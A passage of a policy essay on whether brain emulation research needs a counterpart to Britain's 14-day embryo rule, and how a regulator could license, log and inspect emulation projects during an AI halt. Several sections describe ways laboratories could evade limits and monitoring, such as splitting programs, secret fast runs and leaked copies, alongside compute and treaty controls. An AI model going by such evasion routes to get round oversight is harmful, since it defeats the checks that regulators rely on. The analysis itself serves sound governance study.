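Ministers have neither accepted nor rejected a 28-day limit, saying only that they are considering reform of the HFE Act as a whole. In June 2025 the government told Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, that it would decide how to proceed "at the earliest opportunity". Seven months later it told her that it would decide how it "might move forward". In March 2026 the health department's chief scientific adviser told the HFEA that she understood the need for reform, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026).

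The government gave its clearest statement on 4 June 2026, when Baroness Blake told the Lords debate that it could not pursue immediate reform of the Act in the current session because the legislative programme was full. She said the government was considering options for legislation if time allowed, and would consider Deech's request for a select committee. On 1 July the government repeated that it was considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation (Hansard, *IVF Treatment*, 2026).

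Even if ministers found time for a Bill, it might not change the limit. In its briefing for the June debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA asks for changes in patient protection, online services and penalties, but does not mention the 14-day rule. The omission is understandable, because a clause on embryos could hold up the whole Bill, while fines for bad clinics would upset few people.

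Deech wants the government to publish a draft Bill and let a select committee examine it, as happened before the 2008 Act. She thinks this could take some years. She also sees a risk for those who want a longer limit, because once the Act is open for amendment, MPs and peers can add restrictions as well as remove them.

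## Where limits on brain emulation research could be drawn

The 14-day rule protects embryos from research beyond a certain stage and protects public trust in the scientists who do it. A limit on brain emulation could have either of two main purposes. It might protect the emulated mind, in case a program that reproduces a brain can suffer as the brain could, or protect everyone else by stopping emulation research from turning into the AI development that governments had halted.

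No government or research body seems to have proposed a fixed limit for either purpose. Anyone who wants one has to reason by analogy from embryo research, work on lab-grown brain tissue, and the few proposals philosophers have made about emulated minds.

### Protecting the mind or protecting everyone else

Suppose one laboratory runs a complete emulation of a mouse and gives it simulated electric shocks to study fear. A second laboratory studies a few thousand neurons from a mouse's cortex, works out the rule by which they learn, and publishes the rule as a short piece of code. A limit that protected emulated minds would stop the first project, because the emulated mouse might suffer, and allow the second, because a learning rule can't. A limit on AI development would do the reverse, because an AI company might find the learning rule extremely valuable but would have little use for the emulated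 mouse.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) argues that sentience, by which he means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, can exist without intelligence. An emulated animal might therefore be sentient without being at all intelligent.

The two dangers also arise at different times. An emulated mind can be harmed only while the program is running, so a limit that protects it can focus on what laboratories run. Knowledge that helps AI developers might come earlier, from a map or from recordings of living brains, and nobody can take it back after publication.

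A strict limit meant to protect emulated humans would conflict with using them to help make AI safe. For that use, laboratories would have to run the emulations for years, perhaps at high speed and in many copies, and the limit would forbid most of this.

Limits written for AI can also fail to cover brain emulation. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is preparing to emulate a human. Scientists in the story think emulation is the most promising path to AGI. The company still complies with its government's AI restrictions because none of its models is more advanced than GPT-7 on the relevant benchmarks. The restrictions are based on what a system can do today, so they don't address the danger of what the research is leading to.

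### Proposals for the welfare of emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a technical roadmap after an Oxford workshop that left philosophical and social questions aside. Sandberg (2014) took up some of those questions in *Ethics of brain emulations*. He accepts that the moral status of an emulated animal is uncertain. He proposes a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation may have the same mental life as the original and treat it accordingly. A summary of his 2015 talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that an experiment too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for a virtual one.

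Birch relies more on evidence from behaviour. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to design precautions. Adult insects, fish and mice qualify, but the roundworm *C. elegans* does not yet. He would also count a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal as a candidate if it showed the same pattern of behaviour that made the animal one.

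Even if a half-finished mouse emulation just lies still, Sandberg's principle would give it a mouse's protection from the start. Birch's test might give it none, although a paralysed mouse can feel pain. Sandberg's approach is safer for early research, when emulations are most likely to be faulty.

But treating emulations like animals gives them only as much protection as animals already have. Birch makes this objection to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who would give AI systems that may be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. If a country does not protect laboratory rats, equal treatment would not protect an emulated rat. British scientists don't need an animal research licence to experiment on flies, so under equal treatment they wouldn't need one to experiment on an emulated fly.

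Emulations also raise problems that animals don't. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg worries that flawed early scans could produce damaged minds that somebody would then have a duty to care for. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Chomanski argues that protecting vulnerable emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. This seems right, because whoever controls the computer controls everything the emulation experiences, and a scientist's kindness offers little protection if the project runs out of money or someone steals the file.

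Emulated animals might eventually replace live ones in experiments, which would be a large benefit. But scientists will probably have to experiment on live animals first to make the emulations accurate, as Sandberg pointed out in a talk that Gizmodo reported.

### Neural organoids, the closest case in practice

Regulators already face part of this problem with neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that scientists grow from human stem cells. A typical one is the size of a lentil and contains several million cells. Scientists use them to study how the brain develops and how that development can go wrong, for instance when a pregnant woman catches Zika. Some researchers have connected organoids to muscle tissue or computers.

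Birch describes an experiment in which cortical organoids grew for ten months and produced increasingly strong bursts of synchronised activity. The researchers trained a statistical model on brain recordings from premature babies, and it could estimate the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. The model relied on any similarities between the two and took no account of the differences, so the result does not mean that the organoids were like babies' brains, but Birch still took it as a warning.

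He proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial system that does the brainstem's job would also count. Scientists disagree about whether experience arises in the cortex or in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. But both sides accept that a human whose brainstem has permanently stopped working cannot be conscious, and doctors rely on this when they remove organs from brain-dead patients. Under the rule, a government would still have to decide whether to ban such organoids or to license research on them, as it licenses research on animals.

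British law covers the materials used to make an organoid but not the organoid itself. The HFEA's authority over an embryo ends once scientists have turned it into stem cells, and the Human Tissue Act does not cover material created outside the body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026, concludes that legislation would be premature because current organoids are too simple to be sentient. It suggests several features that could trigger extra ethical review, including greater biological complexity, a connection to an outside environment, and research aims such as reproducing a response to pain.

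In October 2026 the council announced an alliance of regulators, research bodies and tissue banks to write guidance for British scientists. According to *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, the guidance is likely to include a shared understanding of sentience and will consider organoids that scientists combine with computers. The council has also recommended that research funders ask the public whether there are any "red lines" the research should not cross.

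The alliance does not cover emulation, and some of its members would probably lose their authority once emulation begins. The Health Research Authority, for example, says organoid research is within its remit if it involves people or their tissue. By the same reasoning, it could oversee a study of a donated brain, but probably not the program the study produced.

China issued ethical guidelines on organoids in April 2025. Under the guidelines, laboratories should watch for signs of consciousness in several ways, including by recording electrical activity. The guidelines set no numerical thresholds, according to a commentary that the Nuffield Council cites, so neither country has a bright-line limit for organoids.

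The Nuffield Council fears that an early law would be out of proportion to the risk. Birch thinks regulation of potentially sentient AI should "run ahead" of the technology. The history of the 14-day rule supports Birch on timing, since MPs found it easier to agree on a limit that did not stop anyone's current experiment. But they could also base the limit on a visible structure. An early law on organoids or emulation would have to name a sign of sentience before scientists had agreed on one.

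### Mapping a brain without running it

The simplest limit on emulation would allow scientists to map any brain but forbid them to run the map as a program. On almost any view, a stored map feels nothing, so the limit would protect emulated minds very well. It also would not restrict most current work on connectomes.

A rule against running an emulation would do much less to prevent AI development, and a laboratory that had the brain map, the equations and enough computers could break it by starting a program. An embryologist can also break the 14-day rule easily, by letting the embryo grow for longer, but an emulation, unlike an embryo, could be emailed to a colleague abroad.

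The law would also have to define "running". Scientists simulate small circuits to understand a map, and there is no good reason to stop them. The ban would therefore have to apply only to whole brains or to parts above a certain size.

### Species and size

A limit by species would be easy to check, because the laboratory's records should show which animal the brain came from. But it would depend on origin, and so have the same weakness as the old definition of an embryo. It would not cover a network that comes from no particular animal, such as the human-scale CerebroSim.

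Birch's evidence would place a limit that protected possible sentience between the roundworm and the fly. Laboratories already run simplified models of a fly's brain, so they might have to stop. A limit between flies and mice would be further from current work and easier to explain to the public, since many people kill flies, but it would have less scientific support. A ban that covered only human brains would leave emulated monkeys unprotected. None of these limits would do much to prevent AI development, since a mouse's cortex might reveal a general method of learning just as well as a human's would.

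A limit by size sounds more neutral. Suppose the law forbade anyone to run more than 1% of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons:

86 billion × 0.01 = 860 million neurons

A laboratory limited to one per cent of the neurons in a human brain, or about 860 million, could still run about twelve whole mouse brains at once, at about 70 million neurons each. Scientists agree that mice are sentient. The laboratory could instead run 86 adult zebrafish or 860 bees, using Birch's approximate counts of 10 million and 1 million neurons. The limit would also allow an entire human brainstem with some cortex attached, which is close to what the brainstem rule describes.

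A limit on the number of simulated neurons would have to be below about 0.08% of the number in a human brain to exclude a single mouse, and about 70 times lower than that to exclude a bee. Birch argues that brain size is a poor guide to sentience. Programmers could also get around the limit by merging several neurons into one or by splitting a brain between two programs that exchange messages.

### Whose fourteen days?

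A direct copy of the 14-day rule would limit how long an emulation may run. But a computer can run a brain faster or slower than life. At 1,000 times normal speed, 14 days of simulated time pass in about 20 minutes:

14 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 20.16 minutes

With a limit of 14 days on the laboratory's clock instead, the same emulation could live through 14,000 days, or about 38 years. To protect the emulated mind, the limit must be measured in the time the emulation experiences.

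That time limit is much less useful against AI development. A laboratory could run 1,000 copies for 14 simulated days each and get 38 years of work without any copy breaking the limit. A law aimed at AI development would have to count the copies' total work or restrict the hardware.

Pausing is fairly simple to regulate, because the HFE Act's rule for frozen embryos would also suit a paused emulation. Reloading a saved copy is harder. Suppose a laboratory saves an emulation at the end of day 13, then runs day 14 a hundred times from the saved file. No copy has run for more than 14 days, but the laboratory has produced 113 days of experience from one brain. The law could make each copy start from the day count of its saved file, and set a second limit on the total for all copies.

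A more basic problem is that an emulation of an adult brain starts out adult. The 14-day rule ends research before an embryo reaches the later stages of development, but an emulation that can feel pain can feel it as soon as it starts running. A time limit would reduce the amount of suffering but could not rule it out.

A time limit on emulations would also have to specify what happens when the time runs out. A laboratory must destroy an embryo when the experiment ends, but if an emulation has a mind worth protecting, deleting it could be worse than letting it run. The law should probably require the laboratory to pause and store it instead. Someone would then have to decide how long to keep it and whether anyone may ever restart it.

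### Bodies, senses and signs of awareness

Another possible limit would let scientists run an emulated brain but not connect it to a body or senses. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an early emulation, which only needs to run briefly, could work without full bodily abilities, but that a long-lasting one would need to sense and communicate. The limit would therefore tend to keep research at an early stage.

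But the ban might be bad for the emulated mind. Birch discusses "islands of awareness", a term that the philosopher Tim Bayne and two colleagues use for systems that are conscious but cannot show it. An emulation without senses or movement might be one. The ban would also make it harder to tell whether an emulation is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard test for this, and they want one that includes behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances.

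A narrower ban makes more sense as a precaution against dangerous AI. An emulation would be allowed a virtual body in a closed simulation, but no connection to the internet or real machines. This would limit what a capable emulation could do, though it would not stop its developers from learning how it works.

If the purpose is to protect minds, the most natural limit is to stop when the emulation shows signs of awareness, but nobody agrees on the signs. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no accepted "hallmarks" of sentience for organoids. Emulations also raise what Birch calls the gaming problem, which is that a system can display the signs on a known list without having the capacity they are meant to indicate. He gives the example of robotic patients at Imperial College London, which make pained faces when trainee doctors press on them, though no one thinks they are in pain.

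An emulation may still have this problem, even though the animal it copies knew nothing about the test. Programmers have to fill gaps in the map, and they may do it by adjusting the program until it behaves like the animal. If they adjusted an emulated mouse until it nursed an injured paw, that behaviour would be weak evidence of pain. A legal limit would also give developers a reason to remove signs of awareness, if they had to stop work when the first one appeared. Removing the sign might leave the awareness in place.

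Unlike the 14-day rule, this limit would also come too late, since the emulation would already be aware when it took effect.

### Copying and altering an emulation

Copying an emulation increases the number of minds that might suffer and the amount of work they can do, so a ban on running two copies at once would limit both. The ban would have to allow stored backups, because computers copy files all the time.

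Altering an emulation is harder to forbid because scientists must alter it to make it work, as Minnick and colleagues did with their fly model. In the story about OpenMind, the company expects to correct its first human emulation by trial and error, and each failed version might be a person with a brain injury.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* assumes that people can do wrong by taking an undue moral risk even if no harm results. On that view, carelessly altering a human emulation would be wrong even if emulations turned out to feel nothing. An inspector would still need a standard for deciding which alterations are careless.

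A law could try to permit repairs and forbid enhancements, meaning changes that give the emulation abilities the original never had. This limit comes closest to the point where emulation turns into AI development. But a change that improves the emulation's memory might be either a repair or an enhancement, so a committee would have to judge each project.

### How the candidates compare

The table applies the five tests drawn from the history of the 14-day rule. The entries are judgements by analogy.

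| Limit | 1. Observable event and clock? | 2. Same meaning for everyone? | 3. Reason the public can follow? | 4. Room for useful work? | 5. Some distance away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map but never run | Event only: someone starts the program | Mostly, if the law defines "run" | Yes: a stored map feels nothing | Yes for mapping, no for testing models | Not for flies; yes for whole mouse and human brains |
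| Species | Event only: the first run of a listed species | Yes, except for mixed or invented brains | Yes, though people will differ over flies | Yes, if it starts at mammals | Yes, if it starts at mammals |
| Size | No: nothing visible changes at the limit | No: programmers can merge or split neurons | No: 1% is hard to justify | Yes, at 1% | Yes for copied brains; simulations have already passed it |
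| Simulated time | Clock only | Yes, if the law covers copies and pauses | Partly: less time means less possible suffering | Yes: short runs can test a model | Probably: models that can't learn are realistic only briefly |
| Body or senses | Event only: someone connects them | Partly: a virtual body is hard to define | No: isolation may be worse | No: it prevents important tests | No: fly models already have virtual bodies |
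| Signs of awareness | Event only, if anyone can recognise it | No: scientists disagree about the signs | Yes: this is the clearest reason | Yes, until the signs appear | Nobody knows |
| Copying or altering | Event only: a second copy or a change | Yes for copying, no for altering | Yes | Yes for one copy; no without alterations | No: scientists already alter simple models |

No single proposed limit passes every test. A ban on emulating whole brains of listed species does best, but it sets no time limit, so the law could also cap simulated time for the species it allows. For instance, the law could forbid emulating a whole human brain and allow a whole mouse brain to run for a fixed number of simulated minutes. Smaller circuits would need only an ordinary review.

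That combination would mainly protect emulated minds. None of the seven limits would reliably stop AI developers from benefiting from the research, because a laboratory could find a useful learning rule by running a small circuit for a few seconds. To prevent that, a regulator would have to judge what each project might reveal, which is much less certain than measuring how long an emulation has run.

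### Is there a counterpart to the primitive streak?

The best case for giving brain emulation research a counterpart to the 14-day rule starts with the brainstem. The limit would be the moment when an emulated brainstem, or something that does its job, first drives the rest of the brain through cycles of sleep and waking. Researchers could look for this change in the program's activity, which they can record in full. An MP could explain the reason for the limit briefly, since doctors already use the brainstem to decide when someone has died. Scientists could stay within the limit by leaving out the arousal system and studying other parts of the brain.

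Such an event would not need to settle what a mind is. Birch argues that the primitive streak never had much moral significance either. He says the twinning argument assumes that moral status depends on whether an embryo could be the first stage of an individual, that identical twins cannot begin before they split, and that every individual begins at the same stage. He doubts all three assumptions, and suspects that the Warnock Committee agreed on a compromise and then looked for a principle to justify it. The committee's surviving papers suggest that the biology mattered more than he suspects. But if Birch is even partly right, a visible event at roughly the right point could be enough to set a limit.

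The strongest argument against an age limit for brain emulations is that a brain develops gradually, while an emulation may not develop at all. British law already sets an age limit for fish, which it protects in experiments from an early larval stage. Birch thinks this "5-day rule" may well be a mistake, because zebrafish larvae of that age show many of the same pain-related behaviours as adults. An age limit can therefore miss the start of sentience even in a closely studied animal.

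Engineers can add the parts of an emulation in any order. A few lines of code could make a network alternate between activity and rest, but this would show very little about whether it was sentient. An emulated fly might be sentient without anything like a human brainstem. The twinning argument fails for emulations, because anyone with enough hardware can copy a program at any time.

A limit based on a developmental landmark, such as the primitive streak, suits organoids, which do develop, better than emulations of adult brains. It might also suit a program that simulated a brain's growth from the beginning. For a scanned adult brain, the clearest event is the first run of the whole map. That is more like fertilisation than the primitive streak, because running time would be counted from it, and a limit set there would ban whole-brain emulation of that species. Legislators who wanted to allow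 some running time would have to choose a number and defend it as a compromise, without a biological landmark to support it.

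## How emulation projects could be licensed and inspected

A fixed limit would rule out some emulation projects, but a regulator would still have to judge the rest and check that laboratories kept their promises. The HFEA does both for embryo research, though nobody seems to have worked out how to do either for emulation. Putting an imaginary application through the British procedure is a quick way to find out where that procedure would need changing.

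### An invented application

Suppose a British university team asks a hypothetical emulation authority for permission to build a working model from a map of human brain tissue and run it for seven simulated days. The map is real, and was published in 2024 by Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*.

Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman's temporal lobe to reach the source of her epilepsy. The scientists scanned it in 5,019 sections. The sample is about one cubic millimetre and contains 57,180 cells and about 150 million synapses. Only 16,087 of the cells are neurons, about a tenth as many as in a fly's brain and nerve cord. Most of the others are glia, which support the neurons.

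An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, usually makes one synapse with any cell it connects to. But Shapson-Coe and colleagues found an axon that made 53 synapses with a single cell. The team in this invented example wants to know whether these rare, strong connections control how activity spreads through the network.

### Who may run the model, and where

An HFEA research licence covers named premises. Embryos have to stay in an incubator or a freezer, so inspectors know where to look. If the team stores each connection in 16 bytes, the whole network takes up only 2.4 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick:

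150 million × 16 bytes = 2.4 billion bytes

The licence would have to name machines, including any rented from a cloud company, instead of rooms. Each machine would have to log every run and copy of an emulation. An inspector could compare the processor time used with the runs the team declared, much as the HFEA can compare embryos received with embryos used. Unexplained processor time would suggest unlicensed work.

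The role of person responsible needs little change, but the scientist holding it would also control who could open and copy the model. The arrangement would already be failing if that scientist could not produce a current list of people with access, or if a student who had left still had a password.

### Purpose and necessity

Parliament would have to write a new list of permitted purposes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some scientists want to emulate brains to understand perception and memory, and clinicians want to test treatments on them. Others hope for AI built like a human brain, which may be easier to align with human values. During a halt on AI, the list would presumably exclude building AI. The invented team would easily qualify, since its aim is to understand the brain.

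But a purpose describes what the applicants intend, and other people may use the results differently. A paper on how embryos implant is of little use to anyone outside reproductive medicine, whereas a paper on how cortical neurons learn might help any AI developer. The authority would therefore need a further test, which the HFEA doesn't have, of what other people could do with the results. If AI companies kept using discoveries from licensed projects, the authority would know it was applying the test badly.

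The HFEA's necessity test matters because research destroys embryos, but reusing the hypothetical team's map, which is already public, destroys nothing. A necessity test for emulation should instead cover whether the team needs to *run* the model, and for how long. The map shows where the strong connections are but not what they do, so the team has a fair case for running the model. Reviewers might ask why the team needs a human map, since rodents have strong connections too.

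A seven-day run is harder to justify, because a model with fixed connections is realistic only briefly and most of the week would be worthless. The team could add a rule that lets connections strengthen and weaken with use. This would make a long run more realistic, but it would also turn a project about wiring into one about learning, which AI developers would most like to copy. A regulator worried about AI might therefore prefer the cruder model and the shorter run. If the authority never shortened a requested run, it would probably not be applying the test.

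### Reviewers and donors

Outside reviewers would have much to criticise in this application. Experts had fully corrected only 104 of the neurons, making an average of 761 corrections to each. At that rate, the remaining 15,983 would need about 12 million corrections. The software also missed about 11% of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 35% of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. The loss of so much inhibition might make the model's neurons fire uncontrollably.

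The sample is a slab 0.17 millimetres thick, so many of the neurons' inputs were cut off. Only 2,743 neurons have at least 3,000 synapses on their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The team would have to invent the missing inputs, so a reviewer could fairly say that the result was not an emulation of anything.

Finding independent reviewers would be difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so reviewers would often be the applicants' partners or rivals. The authority would need some reviewers from neighbouring fields, including at least one AI researcher who could recognise a dangerous result. Peer review would be a formality if the same few laboratories reviewed each other's applications and rarely asked for changes.

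Embryo donors can usually withdraw consent until scientists use the embryo. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced the release of data from a map of one woman's brain tissue. She can no longer withdraw, because nobody can recall the copies. Donors for future maps would have to agree, before the scan, to whatever strangers might later do with the data.

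Consent is even harder for a whole brain. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that even if an emulation is conscious, it is not necessarily the same person as the original. If it is a different person, the donor's consent does not cover what happens to it. A regulator might not learn that the consent was inadequate until the emulation objected, which it could do only if someone had given it a way to.

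### End points, records and penalties

A named end point is easier to enforce on a program than on an embryo, because a program can stop itself after a set amount of simulated time, while an embryologist has to remember to stop the experiment. The limit would have to apply to the combined time of all copies and restarts, and the team must not be able to switch it off. At 1,000 times normal speed, the seven-day run would be over in about ten minutes, so an inspector could not arrive in the middle of it. The inspector could still find a breach afterward by comparing the total simulated time in the log with the limit, as long as the log was complete.

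The records could be much better than those of an embryo laboratory. If each neuron fired once a second on average, a complete record of seven days would contain about 9.7 billion signals:

16,087 neurons × 604,800 seconds = 9.73 billion

At eight bytes each, that comes to 78 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. An inspector could also rerun the model from its saved starting point and check that the results matched, if the team had recorded any random numbers it used. Nobody can repeat an embryo's development like this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, includes rerunning declared work among its checks. Different results would probably mean that someone had altered the record or the model. But the records would not reveal a copy run elsewhere.

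Inspections every two years, the HFEA's minimum, might uncover bad record-keeping but would be very unlikely to catch a secret ten-minute run. The authority would need continuous readings from the licensed machines and unannounced visits to check that the readings were genuine. For AI data centres, Scher and colleagues suggest on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. A small model on one machine uses too little power to stand out, so whistleblowers would matter at least as much as they do in embryo research.

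The HFEA's penalties would carry over to emulation projects, but a laboratory that lost its licence could still have a copy of the model. The authority could slightly vary the values in each laboratory's copy, in places that don't affect the results, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. That might deter leaks, but it would not recover a leaked file.

On the evidence, the authority should allow the hypothetical team about ten simulated minutes with fixed connections, and require a new application before the team adds any learning rule. It should decide the first application quickly, because the model is tiny and anyone can build one from the public map without permission. The committee should save its time for any application to add a learning rule.

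### Licensing the person, the project and the place

Britain's licensing system for animal experiments may suit some parts of emulation better. Under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, the Home Office regulates experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. It issues separate licences for the establishment, the project and each person who carries out procedures. The HFEA combines the place and the project in one licence and holds a single scientist responsible.

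Personal licences would be practical for emulation because the field is small. A scientist who lost one could not continue the work by moving to another British laboratory. Personal licences would work less well once somebody had finished a model, because a programmer with no training in neuroscience could run it.

The Home Office also weighs the likely harm to animals against the expected benefits. Each project has a limit on how severe the suffering may be, and scientists must use alternatives to animals where they can. An emulation authority could set similar limits and require the fewest copies and the shortest runs that would answer the research question. Vets have long experience of judging pain in living mice, but nobody has experience of judging it in emulated ones, so at first the authority would probably have to use the severity grade that the same experiment would get on a living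 animal.

The animal law combines this judgement with a fixed limit, a ban on experiments on great apes whatever the benefit. It protects only living animals, so it would need amending to cover emulations. Because the law is designed only to protect animals, a project that might reveal how the cortex learns could receive a mild grade and be approved. To support a halt on AI, the authority would have to assess the danger of the knowledge separately.

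### What could a regulator track?

Donated human brain tissue is the closest equivalent to the scarce, perishable embryos that the HFEA tracks. Surgeons seldom remove brain tissue that looks normal, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues used a piece that would otherwise have been thrown away. Hospitals and brain banks keep records of what they supply. But a single brain is enough to make a map that people can copy indefinitely. Controls on human tissue also would not cover animal brains, and a mouse brain may be just as good a source of a learning rule.

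Scanning is easier to monitor. The team that scanned the cubic millimetre used a specialised Zeiss microscope with 61 beams, and a regulator could ask manufacturers to report who buys such machines. The sample's images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and a human brain is more than a million times larger, so it would be extremely hard to scan one in secret. Scanning may be the best control point for now, but it could become a weaker one if scientists adopt expansion microscopy, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a possibly cheaper method for large brains. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until a light microscope can show the synapses, and light microscopes are common.

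Connectome data become much easier to hide once software has turned the images into a list of connections. At 16 bytes each, the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain would take up 1.6 petabytes, only slightly more than the images of one cubic millimetre of brain tissue that Google has already released. A regulator would therefore need to control a large map before anyone extracted the list, perhaps by keeping it in a secure facility to which scientists could send their programs. Restricting access would make it harder to correct errors in the map. Shapson-Coe and colleagues think it infeasible for one laboratory to correct even their small sample by hand, so they let anyone apply to help.

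Large computers are the remaining control point. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table scales down the earlier estimate that a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end chips, assuming that the number of chips needed is proportional to the number of neurons and that the chips are comparable.

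| What someone runs | Neurons | Chips needed | Above the 16-chip limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10,000 to 40,000 | Yes |
| Mouse brain | 70 million | 8 to 33 | Possibly |
| Adult zebrafish brain | 10 million | 1 to 5 | No |
| The cubic millimetre of human cortex | 16,087 | Less than a hundredth of one | No |

The monitoring would easily detect a human emulation but would miss emulations of small circuits. It would probably miss a mouse emulation too, because a laboratory could use fewer chips and run it more slowly. Controlling computers would therefore help to enforce a ban on human emulation, but would not help to find a laboratory that was extracting a learning rule from a small piece of cortex.

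### Hidden breaches, rewards and borders

Suppose that a regulator oversees 18 projects, as the HFEA does, and that each has a 1% chance every year of breaking a limit without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one hidden breach in ten years is 84%:

1 − 0.99<sup>180</sup> = 0.84

The 1% figure is invented, but even at 0.1% the chance would be about 16%. Embryo research can survive an occasional hidden breach because the harm does not spread. A scientist who secretly keeps an embryo to day 15 wrongs the donors and, on some views, the embryo. But if a laboratory works out how the cortex learns and the method reaches an AI developer, people everywhere might be harmed, so an emulation regulator could match the HFEA's record and still fail.

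Emulation developers would also have more reason to cheat than embryo researchers do. A company with a good emulation of a skilled worker could run thousands of copies, and Scher and colleagues think that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power. Governments might want emulation for their own armed forces and refuse to let inspectors in, a problem the HFEA has presumably never faced.

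University embryologists need to publish, and their papers reveal how old the embryos were, which helps outsiders notice breaches of the 14-day rule. An emulation authority might have to stop scientists from publishing dangerous results, and that would weaken this safeguard.

Britain could adopt the 14-day rule alone because the rule protected embryos in British laboratories whatever happened abroad. A British limit to protect emulated minds could work in a similar way if the law also stopped laboratories from sending the emulation files abroad. A halt on AI could not work in one country alone, because developers elsewhere could catch up and a strict British licence would do little to stop them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere,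 the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Harding's case for the British model

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *AI Needs You* (Princeton University Press, 2024) that the history of embryo research is a good guide for AI. Williams explains in *Book Review* that her premise is that people and political processes should regulate AI. She thinks the debates about IVF anticipated many of the moral and technical questions AI now raises, and that the Warnock Committee answered them with clear moral lines and practical rules. About 400,000 IVF babies have since been born in Britain. Harding argues that the law's clarity attracted investment, contrary to the common claim that regulation stifles innovation.

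In *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, a review for the Morning Star, Aylett finds Harding's book useful but politically blind. Harding also uses the 1960s Outer Space Treaty as a model, and Aylett replies that only two relatively stable powers could reach space then, whereas the international order is now more chaotic. This is a serious objection to using British embryo law as a model for anything that needs worldwide agreement, though it does not affect Harding's account of the law itself.

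The IVF figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Fertility clinics did well under the HFE Act, but they didn't want to keep embryos past 14 days, whereas AI companies want to build the systems that a halt would forbid. IVF also became a large industry in the United States with much less federal regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed to British growth.

Harding compares embryo research mainly with AI systems like ChatGPT. Her argument may work better for emulation, because the field is small, relies on donated tissue, and might create something whose moral status people dispute. Parliament could also still act before an industry exists to oppose it, though this would not solve the problem of copied files.

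### Licensing in current AI proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress and mentions no provision on brain emulation in any of them.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced AI model. An embryo law on the same pattern would regulate only pregnancies and let scientists do any experiment. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to Policy Gradients.

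The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the HFEA's system. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grew or what went into developing a model. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, none would require a developer to show that a project was necessary or had a permitted purpose.

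The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't mention brain emulation either, although the institute's "leading answer" in 2024 included uploading people during a halt. The treaty's notes list connectomics among the fields that governments might have to restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The treaty would divide restricted research into "prohibited" work and "controlled" work, which governments would monitor. Licensed emulation would fit the controlled category reasonably well.

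The draft's definitions could still restrict emulation, presumably by accident. It defines AI broadly enough to include an emulated person, and "training" as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including by learning. An emulated person's connections would change whenever they learned something, so, read literally, the draft would treat them as always in training. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100 chips would reach that total in 1.2 days, and 40,000 would take about seven hours. An emulated person running on that many chips could therefore live for about a day at most before the treaty required someone to switch them off.

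Supporters of emulation would need an explicit exemption. The draft lets the treaty's technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. It also requires every country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes forbidden work. Britain's agency could license emulation projects, and the treaty's auditors could work inside laboratories whose projects were hard to distinguish from AI research. But the United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and either could veto the exemption. A British authority could choose which projects to license, but it would not decide where the line fell between emulation and forbidden AI research.
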